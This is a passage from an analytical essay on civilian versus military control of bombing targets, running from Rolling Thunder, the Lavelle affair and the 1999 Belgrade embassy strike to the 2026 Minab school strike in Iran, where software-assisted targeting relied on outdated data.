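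The best-known public account came from Stimson, who justified the bombing in *Harper's Magazine* in 1947. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025) says that Stimson helped make the decision and that the common view of it largely derives from his article. In that view, Truman weighed the bomb against an invasion and chose the lesser evil. Wellerstein's book *The Most Awful Responsibility* disputes this. According to a summary by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society (2025), the book argues that Truman took no part in deciding to use the bomb and did not fully understand the one major decision he did make.

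A president can still be politically responsible for a decision he hardly made, but voters need to know what he did before they can judge him for it. The public story was that one man had made a deliberate choice, so voters could not ask why a committee of scientists and officers had picked the cities, or why a field commander had standing permission to destroy them one after another.

None of these leaders lost office over the bombing. British voters removed Churchill in July 1945, mainly because they preferred Labour's plans for the peace. Truman won the election of 1948. LeMay became head of the US Air Force. Most people in Britain associate Dresden with Harris, although the cabinet had approved his policy.

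Some commanders also had doubts. On 11 August Spaatz (1945) wrote that he had not favoured the atomic bomb when he first heard of it in Washington, just as he had never favoured destroying cities with all their inhabitants. His superiors had told him the bomb would make an invasion unnecessary. In the same note he complained that no airman would have a place at a surrender that air power had brought about.

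Truman's halt to the atomic bombing had a more lasting effect than any of the public explanations. In 1948 his National Security Council adopted a paper that reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for the president but set no such rule for ordinary bombs.

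## Did political control of targets lose the air war over North Vietnam?

The rule of 1948 reserved only atomic weapons for the president, but Lyndon Johnson also closely controlled conventional bombing. In Operation Rolling Thunder, the air campaign against North Vietnam from March 1965 to October 1968, he and a few civilian advisers decided which bridges and fuel depots American aircraft could attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stennis Slams McNamara* (2012) repeats his boast that the airmen "can't even bomb an outhouse without my approval".

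North Vietnam kept supplying the war in the South throughout the campaign, and many officers blamed Johnson's restrictions. In their account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a plan to hit the important targets quickly, but civilians chose to increase the pressure slowly, which gave North Vietnam time to disperse its supplies and build air defences. American aircrews then died attacking minor targets while better ones were left alone. The foreword to Van Staaveren's *Gradual Failure* (2002), an official air force history of the first two years, says the service had never operated "with so many restraints and to so little effect". If the restraints caused the failure, Rolling Thunder is strong evidence for Huntington's second premise, that civilian interference makes forces less effective.

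### How Washington chose the targets

In early 1965 the Joint Chiefs proposed bombing 94 fixed targets within 20 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Parks (1982) describes a slower programme that the Chiefs also proposed: two weeks of strikes on transport routes in southern North Vietnam, six on the road and rail links with China, two on ports and supply dumps, and two on industry outside populated areas. Johnson accepted neither timetable. The first raid hit an ammunition depot and a naval base, both minor targets, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* notes that almost two weeks passed before the next.

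Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, sent proposed targets to the Joint Chiefs, and they passed their recommendations to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. President Johnson decided on many of these recommendations at Tuesday lunches with McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and a few other advisers. The approved targets went back to Sharp in numbered programs, which could also limit the number of flights.

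Washington took more than seven months to order the bombing of North Vietnam's petroleum depots. The Pentagon Papers' *The Air War in North Vietnam*, part of a secret history of the war that the Defense Department completed in 1968, reports that the Chiefs proposed a systematic attack on the depots in November 1965. In March 1966 McNamara recommended hitting seven of them, but Johnson put it off at a Tuesday lunch because of political turmoil in South Vietnam. He decided in favour at the end of May. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, urged him to reconsider, and Rusk asked him to wait while a Canadian diplomat visited Hanoi. The order went out on 22 June. Bad weather delayed the raid, Washington cancelled it because of a press leak, and the aircraft finally attacked on 29 June.

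Most of these delays were for political reasons that Sharp was in no position to judge. He could estimate the damage to a fuel depot, but he could not tell whether bombing it that week would spoil a chance of peace talks.

Washington also closed whole areas to the bombers. In 1965 the rules forbade attacks near the Chinese border, within 30 nautical miles of central Hanoi and within 10 of central Haiphong, the main port, according to Perlego's *Operation Rolling Thunder*. A CIA report of early 1966 found that the restrictions protected almost 80 percent of North Vietnam's limited modern industry. Johnson relaxed some limits later that year, but raids on Hanoi in December brought worldwide criticism over damage to civilian areas. After that, any attack on a target within 10 nautical miles of the city required his specific permission.

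Johnson's main fear was that China or the Soviet Union would enter the war. Rolling Thunder Remembered's *Operation Rolling Thunder* quotes his later explanation that control of the targets was "so essential for preventing World War III". China had sent armies into Korea in 1950, shortly after General MacArthur told President Truman that it was unlikely to intervene. Johnson's advisers disagreed about the danger. In December 1965 the CIA's Richard Helms passed on an estimate that neither country would actively intervene if the Americans bombed the petroleum depots. A month later George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned that resuming the bombing after a pause risked war with China.

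### The Stennis hearings

By the summer of 1967 the airmen had powerful allies in Congress. The Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, chaired by John Stennis of Mississippi, spent most of August hearing ten serving or retired officers and McNamara. Its report, *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967), came out on 31 August and supported the officers on nearly every point.

The subcommittee found that in 1966 aircraft had struck only 22 of the 242 targets on the Joint Chiefs' list, and that fewer than one percent of flights went to those targets. The enemy had shot down more than 660 aircraft over the North, and the subcommittee thought the delays had almost certainly added to the losses by giving North Vietnam time to build its defences. Every officer who answered the question believed that freer bombing would have reduced American casualties in the South. The officers also agreed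 that the most important remaining step was to close the port of Haiphong, which may have handled about 4,700 of the 5,800 tons that North Vietnam imported each day.

McNamara replied that North Vietnam used Haiphong because it was convenient, but could bring in what it needed from China overland and by water. He said he had seen no evidence that heavier bombing would have reduced American casualties in the South, and considerable evidence that it would not have. By then Washington had authorised attacks on 302 of the 359 targets the Chiefs recommended. McNamara said nobody had shown that the other 57 were worth risking American lives. The subcommittee reasonably answered that pilots had already died attacking approved targets that were much less significant.

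McNamara's public position was also awkward. Time reported that he told the senators the bombing had been successful, judged by its stated objectives. One of those objectives was to reduce the flow of men and supplies to the South, but in January he had told another Senate hearing that he did not believe the bombing had significantly reduced it.

The subcommittee faced "diametrically opposed views" and decided that logic and prudence favoured the officers' unanimous professional judgement. But their agreement was strong evidence only if they had reached their opinions independently, and they belonged to the services that were running the war. The subcommittee called no intelligence analyst. Sharp told it that he had seen studies finding that North Vietnam could manage without Haiphong, and added, "I frankly do not believe it." Sir Richard Peirse had responded to the Butt Report with similar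 disbelief.

The report repeated an earlier warning that victory is in doubt when "unskilled amateurs" direct strategy and tactics. But it also praised civilian control, and it called for giving military advice more weight "unless policy reasons to the contrary exist". That exception was broad enough to include the fear of a war with China.

The hearings did get the airmen more targets. Washington approved several the day before Sharp testified, including some in the buffer zone along the Chinese border. The next volume of the Pentagon Papers titles its account of the episode "Senator Stennis Forces an Escalation". In Feaver's terms, the officers had two principals and could take their case to Congress when the president turned them down.

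### What the petroleum raids achieved

In 1966 the Chiefs got raids on a target system they had asked for, North Vietnam's petroleum. They had argued that attacking it would do more damage to the North's ability to move supplies than attacking any other single system, and that it would recover very poorly. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, supported them by citing the oil raids on Germany. In July McNamara told Sharp that the president wanted the complete "strangulation" of the petroleum system, and that this had first priority, with no limit on the flights used for it.

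The bombers had destroyed about 70 percent of the country's bulk fuel storage capacity by the end of July. In September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency reported no evidence of a fuel shortage. Tankers had anchored off Haiphong and unloaded into barges, and more fuel had arrived in drums, which workers hid along roads and waterways.

Airmen can reply that the raids came too late and were still incomplete. North Vietnam had begun dispersing its fuel in the summer of 1965, and Washington kept the storage tanks at two airfields off limits. This is their best argument, because much more of the fuel was in large tanks in early 1965, when a surprise attack could have hit it. But less than 5 percent of North Vietnam's petroleum went to the trucks supplying the war through Laos, so a raid could have destroyed most of the fuel and still left enough for them. Rostow's comparison with Germany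 was also weak. Germany's armored forces and aircraft depended on fuel, much of it made in plants that bombers could attack repeatedly, whereas North Vietnam imported its fuel and its forces in the South needed none of it.

### The JASON studies

The figure for the trucks in Laos came from a group of scientists McNamara had asked to study the war that summer. They worked through the JASON Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which brought in outside scholars for government research. The group spent ten days in June hearing briefings from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House, then split into four teams.

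The scientists reported at the end of August that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. They granted that political constraints had made the bombing less effective, but did not think these could explain the whole failure. North Vietnam had a subsistence farming economy with few useful targets, and most of its military supplies came from China and the Soviet Union. When the Joint Chiefs' planners first listed targets, they found only eight industrial installations worth including, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study based on the Pentagon Papers.

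The scientists had a proposal to promote, a barrier of mines and sensors to stop men and supplies moving south. They got the idea from the office of McNamara, who was already losing faith in the bombing. Sharp had warned that a barrier might need seven or eight divisions and take up to four years. He knew more than the scientists about defending one, but this does not undermine their findings about fuel and factories, which the intelligence agencies largely shared.

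A finding of "no measurable effect" also does not prove that the bombing had no effect. The flow of men and supplies grew during the bombing, but it might have grown faster otherwise. The Stennis subcommittee believed so, and noted that North Vietnam had put more than 500,000 people to work repairing its transport routes. The 1966 study could not show what freer bombing would do, because it covered only the most restricted period.

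JASON's second study, of December 1967, is more useful on that question because it came after Johnson had approved power stations, a steelworks, airfields and most of the Chiefs' other targets. It again found that the bombing had no measurable effect on military operations in the South. Since the bombing began, North Vietnam's allies had given it almost $600 million in economic aid and another $1 billion in military aid, together worth over four times what the bombs had destroyed. The scientists thought the country had become a stronger military power than it was before the bombing. The test was incomplete, though, because Washington had still not let the airmen close the port of Haiphong.

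### An enemy that needed few supplies

In January 1966 Sharp predicted that properly executed bombing would either bring the enemy to the conference table or make the insurgency "wither from lack of support". The second outcome depended on how much outside support the insurgency needed. A government review of 1969 recorded an estimate by the CIA and McNamara's old office that the communist forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day. The review also estimated that bombing destroyed between 20 and 35 percent of the supplies passing through Laos. At a loss of 35 percent, North Vietnam had to send about 23 truckloads a day for 15 to arrive (15 ÷ 0.65). It could easily do so, because its traffic used less than 15 percent of the roads' capacity.

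The Joint Chiefs and the American command in Saigon disputed this conclusion. They thought North Vietnam could not replace the supplies it lost, and that closing the ports and heavily bombing the land routes would leave it unable to continue the war.

Mark Clodfelter, a historian and former air force officer, argued against the airmen in *The Limits of Air Power* (1989). American bombing doctrine assumed an industrial enemy with large armies in constant battle, but for most of Johnson's presidency the enemy fought mainly as guerrillas, who could choose when to fight and needed few supplies from the North. Removing Johnson's restrictions would have allowed more bombing without making it suited to a guerrilla war. Johnson also wanted a stable, non-communist South Vietnam, and bombing the North could not make the government in Saigon popular or competent.

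The political scientist Robert Pape reached a similar conclusion by asking how bombing changes an enemy's mind. He thinks it works mainly by "denial", convincing the enemy that his military strategy will fail. Bombing supply lines can convince an army that needs fuel and shells every day, but it is much less effective against guerrillas. Hurting civilians or the economy seldom works. Weapons and Warfare quotes his judgement that no evidence shows the Chiefs' "sharp knock" would have done better in 1965 than it did in 1967.

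Neither the airmen's claim nor Pape's can be tested directly, because the United States did not launch a sudden attack on all 94 targets in 1965. Such an attack would have met weaker defences and might have shocked Hanoi's leaders, but it would also have come when the insurgency depended least on the North and when Johnson most feared China. The bombing of the South is another reason to doubt that Washington's target lists decided the war. Clodfelter wrote in a 2015 article for NDU Press that about four million tons of bombs fell on South Vietnam and one million on the North. Commanders had much more freedom in the South but still did not win.

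### Why Linebacker does not settle it

Many airmen cite the bombing of 1972 in reply to Clodfelter and Pape. North Vietnam invaded the South that spring, and President Richard Nixon mined Haiphong harbour and bombed the North from May to October in Operation Linebacker. In December, after peace talks broke down, he sent B-52s to bomb targets around Hanoi and Haiphong for eleven days in Linebacker II. The two sides signed a peace agreement in January 1973. *The Strategic Significance of Linebacker II* reports that the air force mostly saw the December raids as a model for how it should have fought the whole war, until critics began to challenge that view in the late 1980s.

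The trouble with the comparison is that much more had changed than the president's control of targets.

| | Rolling Thunder, 1965–68 | Linebacker campaigns, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| How the enemy fought | Mostly as guerrillas | With tanks, heavy artillery and regular divisions |
| Supplies the enemy needed | Few | Many |
| Danger of Chinese or Soviet entry | Serious, in Johnson's view | Much smaller after Nixon's diplomacy with both |
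| American aim | A stable, non-communist South Vietnam | A settlement that let American forces leave |
| Bombs | Mostly unguided | Some laser-guided |
| Limits on targets | Many | Fewer |

If Clodfelter and Pape are right, the bombing should have worked better in 1972 even under Johnson's restrictions, because an army with tanks needs a steady supply of fuel and ammunition. The Senate's staff study was very sceptical about bombing, but it conceded in October 1972 that the mining and bombing might considerably reduce North Vietnam's ability to fight such a war. Nixon could also loosen the restrictions more safely than Johnson, because he had visited Beijing in February and was improving relations with Moscow, where he held a summit later in May.

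Linebacker was also subject to political control. The Nixon Library holds a top-secret list of questions about a December bombing plan, including how much danger foreign ships would face and which strikes would kill the most civilians. Whoever wrote the list assumed that the bombers would avoid the Chinese buffer zone. The copy shows no year, but the questions fit 1972.

The campaign held up as a model also achieved only a modest result. The agreement resembled the draft the two sides had reached in October, before the B-52 raids, and it let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, which they conquered in 1975.

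The restrictions on Rolling Thunder probably increased American losses of aircraft and lives, because they gave the defenders time and made pilots return to a few predictable areas. The evidence that they caused the United States to lose the war is much weaker. The campaign gives some support to Huntington's second premise, because civilian control made particular operations less efficient. But the airmen had the wrong theory of the enemy for most of those years, and more autonomy would not have corrected it.

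### The Lavelle affair

Johnson stopped the bombing of the North in 1968, and Nixon at first continued that policy. American reconnaissance aircraft still flew over the North with fighter escorts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes*, the escorts could bomb only in "protective reaction", when the enemy fired at American aircraft or activated radar against them.

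General John Lavelle took command of the air force in Vietnam in July 1971, when the signs pointed to an invasion. According to *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026), his superiors encouraged him to be aggressive. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told him that it was a bad time to ask for new rules, but that he should make "maximum use" of his existing authority. That winter, North Vietnam linked its radars so that missile crews could wait until the last moment to switch on their own radars. Lavelle decided that this network was tracking every flight, and that every flight therefore met the condition for a strike.

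On 23 January 1972 Lavelle's aircraft bombed an airfield at Dong Hoi, and the crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle said they could not report "no reaction". He later explained that he had meant them to report a reaction by radar, but his operations officer told the unit to report enemy fire. The official form had no box for radar, so intelligence analysts entered anti-aircraft fire, and they did the same after later raids. One of them, Sergeant Lonnie Franks, wrote to his senator that he and others had been "falsifying classified reports", quoted in WGBH's *Family Fights for Honor of Rogue Vietnam General* (2012).

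Air force investigators counted 28 unauthorised missions, and Lavelle lost his command. In April the air force announced that he had retired for personal and health reasons. After hearings that autumn, a Senate committee voted 14 to 2 to keep him on the retired list as a major general, two ranks below his former rank.

White House tapes later showed that Nixon had wanted much of this bombing. On 3 February 1972 he told Ellsworth Bunker, the ambassador in Saigon, that the American commander there could hit missile sites, "period". He refused to change the rules openly because he was about to visit China and feared protests. "Do it, but don't say it," he told Bunker. In June he said privately that he did not want "a man persecuted for doing what he thought was right", but later that month he told the press that Lavelle had exceeded his authorization and that it was proper to relieve him.

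Laird wrote in 2007 that he had authorised Lavelle to apply the rules "liberally". The Los Angeles Times' *Decades-long push for a general's exoneration gains new urgency* (2010) reports that James Woolsey, the chief counsel to the Senate committee in 1972, also came to think Lavelle had been wrongly accused. In 2010 the Senate refused President Obama's request to restore Lavelle's rank. A committee under William Webster, a former FBI director, concluded in 2015 that Lavelle's service in Vietnam, unlike his earlier career, had not been honourable. Congress raised him by one rank, to lieutenant general, in the defence act for 2025.

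Clodfelter argues that Lavelle broke no rules, falsified nothing and deserves his fourth star. He makes a strong case that Lavelle was not running a private war, since accurate summaries of about 70 percent of the disputed strikes went up the chain of command as far as Nixon. But the November and January raids came before Nixon's conversation with Bunker, so it cannot have authorised them. After another raid in early January, the Joint Chiefs also warned that it had broken the rules and that commanders should not repeat it. Even if Lavelle never meant to deceive anyone, his careless order led subordinates to record enemy fire they had no evidence of.

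### The right to decide

Even if the airmen were right that freer bombing would have shortened the war, Johnson was entitled to refuse it. Clodfelter calls the outcomes a government wants to avoid its "negative objectives", and Johnson's included a war with China. He gave up some military advantage to make that war less likely. Officers could advise him on the advantage, but the decision about how much risk the country should run was his. Under Feaver's principle that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong, it was his even if he exaggerated the danger.

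This right did not allow McNamara to disguise a political choice as a military one. The Stennis subcommittee accepted that the risk of a Soviet or Chinese reaction to closing Haiphong was a "serious and legitimate question", but it objected to his claim that closing the port was also militarily unimportant. The CIA agreed with McNamara about the port, so he was probably sincere. Even so, a minister who has political reasons for overruling officers should state them, because voters can judge those reasons better than they can judge estimates of road capacity.

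Johnson's fear of a wider war also gave some protection to North Vietnamese civilians. American raids killed an estimated 52,000 of them, and the number would probably have been higher if he had not restricted bombing around Hanoi and Haiphong.

Johnson's government did not explain the bombing honestly. In 1965 it told the public that the bombing was meant to stop infiltration into the South, while officials privately hoped to raise morale there and break Hanoi's will. But the public knew the bombing was Johnson's policy. In March 1968 he cut it back and announced in the same speech that he would not run for re-election.

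Nixon gave his permission in secret, so Lavelle took the blame for bombing the president had wanted. Voters re-elected Nixon that November without knowing what he had told Bunker.

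## What happened when later governments gave air commanders more freedom?

The generals who ran the Gulf War of 1991 had served in Vietnam as younger officers, and they did not want another president choosing targets. On 16 January, as the bombing of Iraq began, President George H. W. Bush told Americans that this would not be another Vietnam and that the troops would not have to fight "with one hand tied behind their back". He let his commanders approve most targets. Some later governments have delegated more of these decisions and others fewer, and more than once they or their generals have tightened control after bombs killed many civilians.

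### Baghdad, 1991

Planners at air force headquarters called their first draft of the campaign Instant Thunder, to distinguish it from Rolling Thunder. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the main target list before the war. After that, the air commander's staff in Riyadh chose what to bomb each day.

Washington still interfered when it had a political reason. The commanders thought the Scud missiles Iraq fired at Israel had little military importance. Cheney and Powell made them send many aircraft to hunt for the launchers anyway, because the Arab members might have left the coalition if Israel had joined the war.

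In the early hours of 13 February, two American stealth aircraft each dropped a laser-guided bomb on a reinforced building in Amiriyah, a district of western Baghdad. The planners called it the al-Firdos bunker and believed that Iraqi intelligence had started using it as a command post. Hundreds of civilians were sleeping inside. Estimates of the dead run from about 200 to more than 400.

American officials insisted that the building was a military target, blamed the Iraqi government for letting civilians into it, and disciplined nobody. Human Rights Watch objected in *Needless Deaths in the Gulf War* (1991) that the Americans knew the building had been a civilian shelter during Iraq's war with Iran, and that they should have given a warning before treating it as a military target. This objection holds even if the planners were right about the command post, because evidence of military use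 did not rule out civilian use.

Powell and General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces, then began checking every proposed target in Baghdad themselves. Bombers stayed away from the centre of the city for several days and attacked only a few targets there in the last two weeks of the war. No second shelter burned, but so few bombs fell on the capital that we can learn little from this about how good the checking was.

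The coalition seems to have lost little from the new review, although some planners complained that it had in effect ended the strategic campaign. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the air force commissioned, concluded that the attacks on Iraq's leadership and communications had neither overthrown the regime nor completely cut its links with its army. Most of those attacks came before 13 February. Two generals tightened the approval process for largely political reasons, although Huntington thought officers should not reason that way.

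### Kosovo, 1999

NATO went to war in March 1999 to make Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević withdraw his forces from Kosovo, where they were driving out the Albanian majority. NATO's nineteen member governments had to agree on the broad kinds of target. If attacking a target looked politically risky or likely to kill many civilians, the leaders of the larger allies also examined it, and any of them could object. President Jacques Chirac of France held up attacks on bridges in Belgrade.

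Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded NATO's aircraft, found this maddening. He told the US Senate after the war that he would have gone for the "head of the snake" in Belgrade on the first night. He also disagreed with his superior, General Wesley Clark, who wanted to bomb the Yugoslav troops in Kosovo. The Washington Post later described a videoconference in which Short called a planned raid on a police headquarters in Belgrade "the jewel in the crown". Clark said his jewel was B-52s bombing across Kosovo. Short remarked that they had different jewellers, and Clark answered, "My jeweler outranks yours."

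Short and Clark disagreed, so a politician who wanted to defer to military expertise would have had to choose between them. Short was applying air force doctrine, while Clark wanted to stop the troops whose crimes were the reason for the war. Most analysts who later examined the bombing of those troops found that it had destroyed far less equipment than NATO first claimed. Short was therefore probably right about what aircraft could do, though Clark probably understood better what the allied governments were fighting for.

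On 7 May an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 other people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained to Congress in July how his agency had proposed the wrong building. An officer had the arms agency's street address and estimated its position from the numbering on nearby streets, a method never meant for aiming bombs. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still showed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer doubted that it was the right building and telephoned colleagues to say so, but the raid went ahead. According to Tenet, this was the only target the CIA proposed in the campaign.

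President Bill Clinton apologised publicly within days. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later agreed to pay $28 million for the building. In April 2000 Tenet dismissed one CIA officer and reprimanded six others. The Chinese government never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

More people with political authority had a say in choosing targets during NATO's campaign than in almost any earlier air war, but none of them stopped the raid that hit an embassy. They could ask whether an arms agency was worth bombing and how many people nearby might die, but they had no way of noticing that the picture they were shown was of an embassy.

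A cruder kind of control probably saved more lives. On the day of the embassy raid, NATO cluster bombs, which scatter bomblets over a wide area, hit a market and hospital grounds in the city of Niš. Human Rights Watch reported in 2000 that the White House then told American forces to stop using cluster bombs. British aircraft continued to drop them. The American order did not depend on intelligence about any particular building.

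Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing killed about 500 Yugoslav civilians in 78 days. During the same weeks, Yugoslav forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo. If Short was right that a heavy first blow would have ended the war sooner, some people in Kosovo suffered because the allies were cautious about bombing Belgrade. Nobody can show that he was right, but it would be a mistake to count the deaths that slower bombing prevents without also considering the harm done in a longer war.

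### Trump's first delegations, 2017

President Donald Trump gave commanders more freedom as a matter of principle. According to Brooks, he declared parts of Yemen and Somalia areas of "active hostilities", loosened the rules of engagement there and in Afghanistan, and reduced the need for high-level approval of drone strikes. Trump said officers fighting the Islamic State "don't have to call me to get approval to go into battle". In May 2017 he credited recent successes to the "total authorization" he had given the military. James Mattis, his defense secretary, said the president had delegated authority to him and allowed him to delegate it further.

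By then Trump had already shown how he might respond to a failure. On 29 January, nine days after he took office, American commandos raided a village in Yemen. A Navy SEAL, William "Ryan" Owens, and a number of villagers died. Trump had approved the raid. A month later he told Fox News that planning had begun before he took office and that the generals had wanted to do it. "They lost Ryan," he said. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, which ran American operations in the Middle East, told the Senate in March that he was responsible. He estimated that between four and twelve civilians had died.

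Votel was answering for his competence, as Huntington expects a general to do. But Owens's death also resulted from Trump's decision to approve the raid, and Votel could not take over that responsibility by volunteering for it. Trump took political credit when delegation seemed to work, but he blamed the generals for this raid even though he had not delegated the decision.

On 17 March an American aircraft dropped a single guided bomb on a house in western Mosul, where Iraqi troops were fighting the Islamic State. American military investigators reported in May that two snipers on the roof had been firing at Iraqi soldiers, who asked for help. The Americans chose a bomb that should have damaged only part of the upper storey, but the house collapsed. The investigators counted 105 civilians dead, including four in a neighbouring building, and could not account for another 36. They concluded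 that Islamic State fighters had packed the house with explosives, which the bomb set off. Neither the Iraqis nor the Americans had known that families were sheltering there, partly because bad weather had kept surveillance aircraft away for the previous two days. The investigators found no breach of the rules. Some survivors and neighbours denied that there had been explosives in the house.

In December 2016, while Barack Obama was still president, the coalition allowed advisers near the front to approve strikes like the one in Mosul. Critics linked the Mosul strike to Trump's delegations of authority, which does not fit well with this timing. The change had a strong military reason, since a soldier under sniper fire cannot wait an hour for a headquarters in Baghdad. It also put the person approving a strike under the same pressure as the soldier asking for it.

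Trump's administration made delegated decisions harder to examine afterwards. Brooks reports that an internal Pentagon memo in May 2019 restricted what officials could show Congress about operational plans. Officials were generally to provide a summary instead of the document. A defence official explained that the department's leaders were worried about congressional interference.

### Hegseth and the strike rules

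The Biden administration moved toward tighter control of air commanders after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The Pentagon punished nobody for the strike, but it hired staff to study how American operations harmed civilians and to advise commanders before they attacked.

Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, thought the military had too many restraints. In a 2024 book quoted in Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026), he complained that "academic rules of engagement" restricted soldiers. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders about whom and what its forces may attack, and they are often stricter than the law of war. Hegseth blamed military lawyers for them, although commanders issue these rules, according to The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement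 from US in Iran*. The article also reports that he fired the services' top lawyers and closed Pentagon offices that worked on civilian harm.

The wider changes are less well documented. More than a dozen current and former national security staff, nearly all anonymous, told ProPublica that Trump and his aides had lowered the level at which someone could authorise lethal force and widened the categories of permitted targets. The staff cuts are better documented. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an article by Bloomberg reporters, says that staff across several civilian-harm teams fell by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. *The ultimate lawyer is the commander*, from the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, also gives the 90 percent figure but says Central Command kept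 a third of its team.

On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement". He said soon afterwards that he and the president had personally granted the troops "maximum authorities". A defender of this approach, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US when it comes to war*, thought it good "to constrain the warfighter as little as possible".

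The argument for looser rules is about speed as well as toughness. Early in March, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 percent and its drone attacks by 83 percent, according to Defense One (2026). Each launcher that American aircraft destroyed could no longer fire at a city or a base, and a crew that waits for permission to strike may lose sight of its target. Caine's figures don't show how much of the fall was due to looser rules, since more than a thousand attacks in the first day would have done heavy damage under any rules. But speed does save lives on one's own side, and sometimes among civilians.

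American officers have not always wanted loose rules either. In Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders who needed local people's help imposed tighter ones, according to TribLive. In July 2009 McChrystal, newly in command in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses. The United Nations mission there found that air attacks killed about half as many civilians in 2010 as in 2009, although Obama had sent many more troops and the fighting had grown worse. Soldiers complained that the rules put them in danger, and some were probably right. McChrystal's order is still the best evidence from these wars that tighter control can reduce harm and not just slow operations.

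### How the targets for Iran were chosen

The United States had bombed Iran once before, in June 2025, when B-2s attacked its nuclear sites in Operation Midnight Hammer. A commentary at RUSI, a British defence institute, contrasts that raid with delegated authority in the strict sense, which lets a commander on the spot use weapons at his own discretion within limits set beforehand. In Midnight Hammer, people made the important choices centrally and in advance. The commentary argues that deciding this way keeps human judgement but moves it to the point "where it can be exercised properly".

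Planners also chose the opening targets of the 2026 war in advance, but there were far more of them. American forces hit more than a thousand in 24 hours, while AWPD-1 had allowed six months for 154 targets. In the usual process, intelligence analysts identify a possible target, imagery specialists and "targeteers" study it, lawyers review it and a commander approves it. According to Hvylya, the lawyers only advise.

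Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that American forces were attacking naval targets and missile sites in southern Iran while Israel struck launch sites in the west. One of the naval targets was an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound in the town of Minab. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school beside the compound, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Other counts are higher, and a group of senators gave 175 in *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Civilian Harm, War in Iran* (Office of Senator Luján, 2026).

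### What investigators have established about Minab

Central Command began a full investigation in March. The Pentagon has not published it, so most of what we know about its findings comes from officials who took part and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. In the account that the Los Angeles Times printed, they described a series of small failures.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite pictures showed that walls separated it from the compound by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The New York Times found that the targeting staff had relied on pictures about seven years old, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

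The officials also blamed haste. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, which left less time to check the final list. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams looked at the site, partly because few of their staff were left and partly because the military had decided to leave them out of the planning. Their review was never compulsory, but it would have included mapping the civilians nearby, and reviewers could have found the school from its website and painted walls. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

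AI's documented role is narrower than some headlines suggest. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources and helps officers plan attacks. Staff loaded the site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. The officials said some staff expected Maven to warn them about old or contradictory intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

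So the mistake about the school was older than the software. The officials allege that people checked less because they believed a machine was checking, but their accounts do not establish that a machine decided to attack the school. Heather Roff, who wrote the Pentagon's AI principles, told WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* that the AI model Claude had been part of Maven for a couple of years. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was fighting the Pentagon over its contract at the time. The military reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran, but that does not show whether Claude was involved at Minab.

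A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this "went beyond negligence". It saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as was another that day that scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a court would need to convict. The senators' letter lists a further allegation that an air strike on a highway bridge killed eight people and had no military value. No published American inquiry has confirmed or rejected that allegation.

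Minab closely resembles the embassy bombing of 1999. In both cases an old database entry listed the wrong use for a building, somebody in American intelligence had reason to know better, and the doubt never reached the people who could have cancelled the attack. If a president had reviewed the Minab target list line by line, as Johnson did with his, he would have read "Revolutionary Guard facility" and probably approved the strike. For errors of this kind, making it someone's job to check that entries are still accurate matters much more than whether targets are approved at a higher or lower level.

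The case for speed is also weakest here. A mobile launcher may drive away, and the snipers in Mosul were shooting at people, but the school had been in the same place for years. Planners could have checked it before the war began or left it until the second day. A defender could answer that the naval compound next door had to be hit at once, before Iran's boats could put to sea, but that would justify attacking only the compound.

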